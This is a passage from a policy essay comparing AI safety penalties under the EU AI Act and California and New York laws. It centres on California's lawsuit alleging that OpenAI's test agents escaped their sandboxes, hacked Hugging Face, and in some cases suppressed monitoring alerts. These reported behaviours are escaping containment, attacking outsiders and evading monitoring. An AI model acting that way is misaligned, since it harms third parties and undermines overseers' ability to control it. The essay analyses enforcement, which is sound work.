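The Act may also not cover failures during development, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable pre-release model. It isn't clear how the exemption applies to a test that uses both, or to an attack on an outside company that begins in a private test.

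### Reports and promises in American states

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they will respond to serious incidents. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

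The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain words and state whether it involved a model in internal use, but it doesn't have to give the cause. The law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if the model used it against its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increased the risk of catastrophe by doing so. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may fall outside the definition if nobody is hurt.

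New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has added an audit requirement. An audit can establish whether a developer follows its published plan, which the other two states can't easily find out from reports alone. As with Facebook's privacy assessments, the audits' usefulness will depend largely on what the auditors are allowed to see.

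### The maximum penalties

The EU's fines depend on the size of the company, and the American ones mostly depend on the number of violations.

| Law | Main conduct it penalizes | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Breaking the duties for high-risk systems, including quality management and corrective action | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | December 2027 or August 2028 |
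| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, or refusing information or access to the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish the required documents, report an incident or follow the company's own plan, or making false statements | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Failing to report, or making false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

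Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists two other levels of fine in Article 99. A company that uses AI in a way the Act prohibits can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, and one that gives authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000 for breaking the duties on corrective action. The lower limit makes a fine less likely to bankrupt a small company, but it weakens the deterrent if skipping a safeguard saves more than €300,000.

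*Article 101* requires the Commission to consider any commitments the company has made under the code of practice when it sets a fine, along with the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. Before it decides, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026 and doesn't appear to have announced any by late November.

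Only New York sets a higher maximum for a repeat violation. In the EU, authorities can consider previous violations when they set a fine, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, but the maximum stays the same.

New York's higher penalty also doesn't apply to every repeated failure. The law penalizes a company for failing to report an incident or lying about it. If agents escaped from a developer's sandbox five times and the developer reported each escape truthfully and on time, it wouldn't have violated those duties. California's law covers slightly more, because an escape might show that the developer had broken its own plan. A developer can reduce that risk by promising less in the plan.

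The penalties for hiding an incident are low as well. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company reports a failure when doing so costs no more than the expected penalty for hiding it. If a developer thinks California has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident and expects the maximum penalty of $1 million, it will report only if reporting costs no more than $100,000. Responding to a single subpoena could cost more. The calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation, and California protects some employees who report dangers, which raises the chance of discovery.

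The EU also has a penalty aimed more directly at unfinished corrections. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* describes a new Article 75c, which allows daily penalties for continuing violations in the cases it covers. By the guide's calculations, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million over a year. Its maximum single fine at the 3% level is €300 million, which the daily penalties could exceed after a little over seven months. Like the growth limits on Boeing and Wells Fargo, a daily penalty gives a company a reason to finish the correction sooner.

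### From a letter to a lawsuit

American regulators have so far relied on older consumer laws to respond to OpenAI's escaped agents. In early August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company, demanding that it preserve its records and stop the risky tests. They also called on OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General. Such protection might help prevent a recurrence, since some employees had seen the warning signs in May.

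The letter carried no immediate penalty. Alabama escalated on 24 August by subpoenaing OpenAI for more information. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but it had other reasons to do so.

An official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, any case it brings is more likely to begin with an order to change its practices than with a fine, as its case against Facebook did.

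California, which did not sign the August letter, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA. On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape, ignored or missed signs that they had done so, and misled the public about its safeguards.

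The suit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

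California has asked for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants court orders on how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. Engadget reports that these orders would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has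 ruled on the allegations.

Pusateri has a point about other developers, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also found that their models hacked outside systems. But California could answer that a company is still responsible for its failures even if its competitors had similar ones. Suing one developer may also make the others more careful, as fining one paper mill seems to have made neighbouring mills more careful.

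The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. California alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state argues that without more detail, nobody outside the company can analyse the incidents and determine how to prevent them. OpenAI describes its efforts as extensive and transparent.

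In the suit, the California Attorney General says that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control over its agents in tests. The company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, as Rijo (2026) points out in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*. An investigation with legal powers appears to have brought out information that voluntary disclosure hadn't. But the state then used the number against the company, and also cited OpenAI's October report that some of its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to look less closely at its own logs. This conflict between learning and accountability led Wei and Heim to suggest separate reporting systems for the two.

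If California wins, the effect of the court's order will depend heavily on its wording. An order to secure the service that agents used in July would do little, because OpenAI has already removed that service from its sandboxes. A broad order to test safely might be hard to enforce, because the two sides could disagree about what it required. The court could instead order OpenAI to show an outside examiner, before each high-risk test, that its staff can stop the agents within a set time.

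### Four hundred thousand dollars or a billion

The possible penalties in California and Europe differ enormously. If a Californian court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be

$$80 \times \$2{,}500 \times 2 = \$400{,}000.$$

A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in just over five minutes. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for the same company would be

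$$0.03 \times \$40\text{ billion} = \$1.2\text{ billion},$$

or about 11 days of revenue, and 3,000 times the Californian figure.

Neither number is a forecast. The first depends on California proving a violation in all 80 incidents. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and Rijo notes that the complaint describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The first number also depends on the court counting one violation per incident. If the court instead counted one for each of the 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack, that attack alone could cost the two defendants $3.5 million.

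The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements instead of incidents. In a California case against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted brochures and other communications with patients and doctors. At $1,250 per violation, the penalties came to $302 million after an appeal in 2022. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its testing and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state would have to persuade the court to count that way, and judges can set an amount well below the maximum.

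The fine would reach $1.2 billion only if the Act covers the conduct and the Commission finds it intentional or negligent and imposes the maximum. The $40 billion figure is only an illustration. The Act bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing developer may be far below its current revenue. If last year's turnover was $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

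At the low end of this range, the California penalties would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. An order that delayed its testing for even a week could cost the company far more than $400,000.

### What fines have changed so far

Privacy regulators have been fining AI companies for longer than anyone else, and their two best-known cases give little support for relying on fines alone.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The authority found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis, had not told people enough about this use, had not reported a data breach and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

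The same regulator had achieved more in 2023 without a fine. At the end of March, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a form for people who didn't want OpenAI to train on their data, and a question about users' ages. Losing access to a whole country led OpenAI to make changes much faster than the fine could have, much as the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. But some of the changes were modest. A child could still lie about their age, and the regulator later considered the earlier violations serious enough to punish anyway.

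Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine for identifying people. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for using people's faces without a legal basis, and ordered it to stop collecting data on their residents and delete what it had. France gave it two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In 2023, the French regulator found that Clearview had sent no proof of compliance and charged it another €5.2 million. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 and warned that it could owe up to €5.1 million more if it didn't stop.

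These fines add up to €95.7 million, and they don't seem to have changed what Clearview does with Europeans' photographs. This is one continuing practice rather than a repeated failure. The company has no office in the EU and maintains that European data protection law doesn't apply to it. In Becker's terms, it can expect to pay close to nothing as long as regulators can't collect, however large the fines. Even France's daily penalty for delay gave Clearview little reason to act. The Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which would put pressure on people who might want to travel to Europe.

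An American court had more influence, because Clearview couldn't ignore a court in its own country. In May 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric data law and agreed to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to its database. The settlement still allowed it to serve police forces outside Illinois and collect more photographs. California also has the advantage of being close to home for OpenAI, whose headquarters are in San Francisco.
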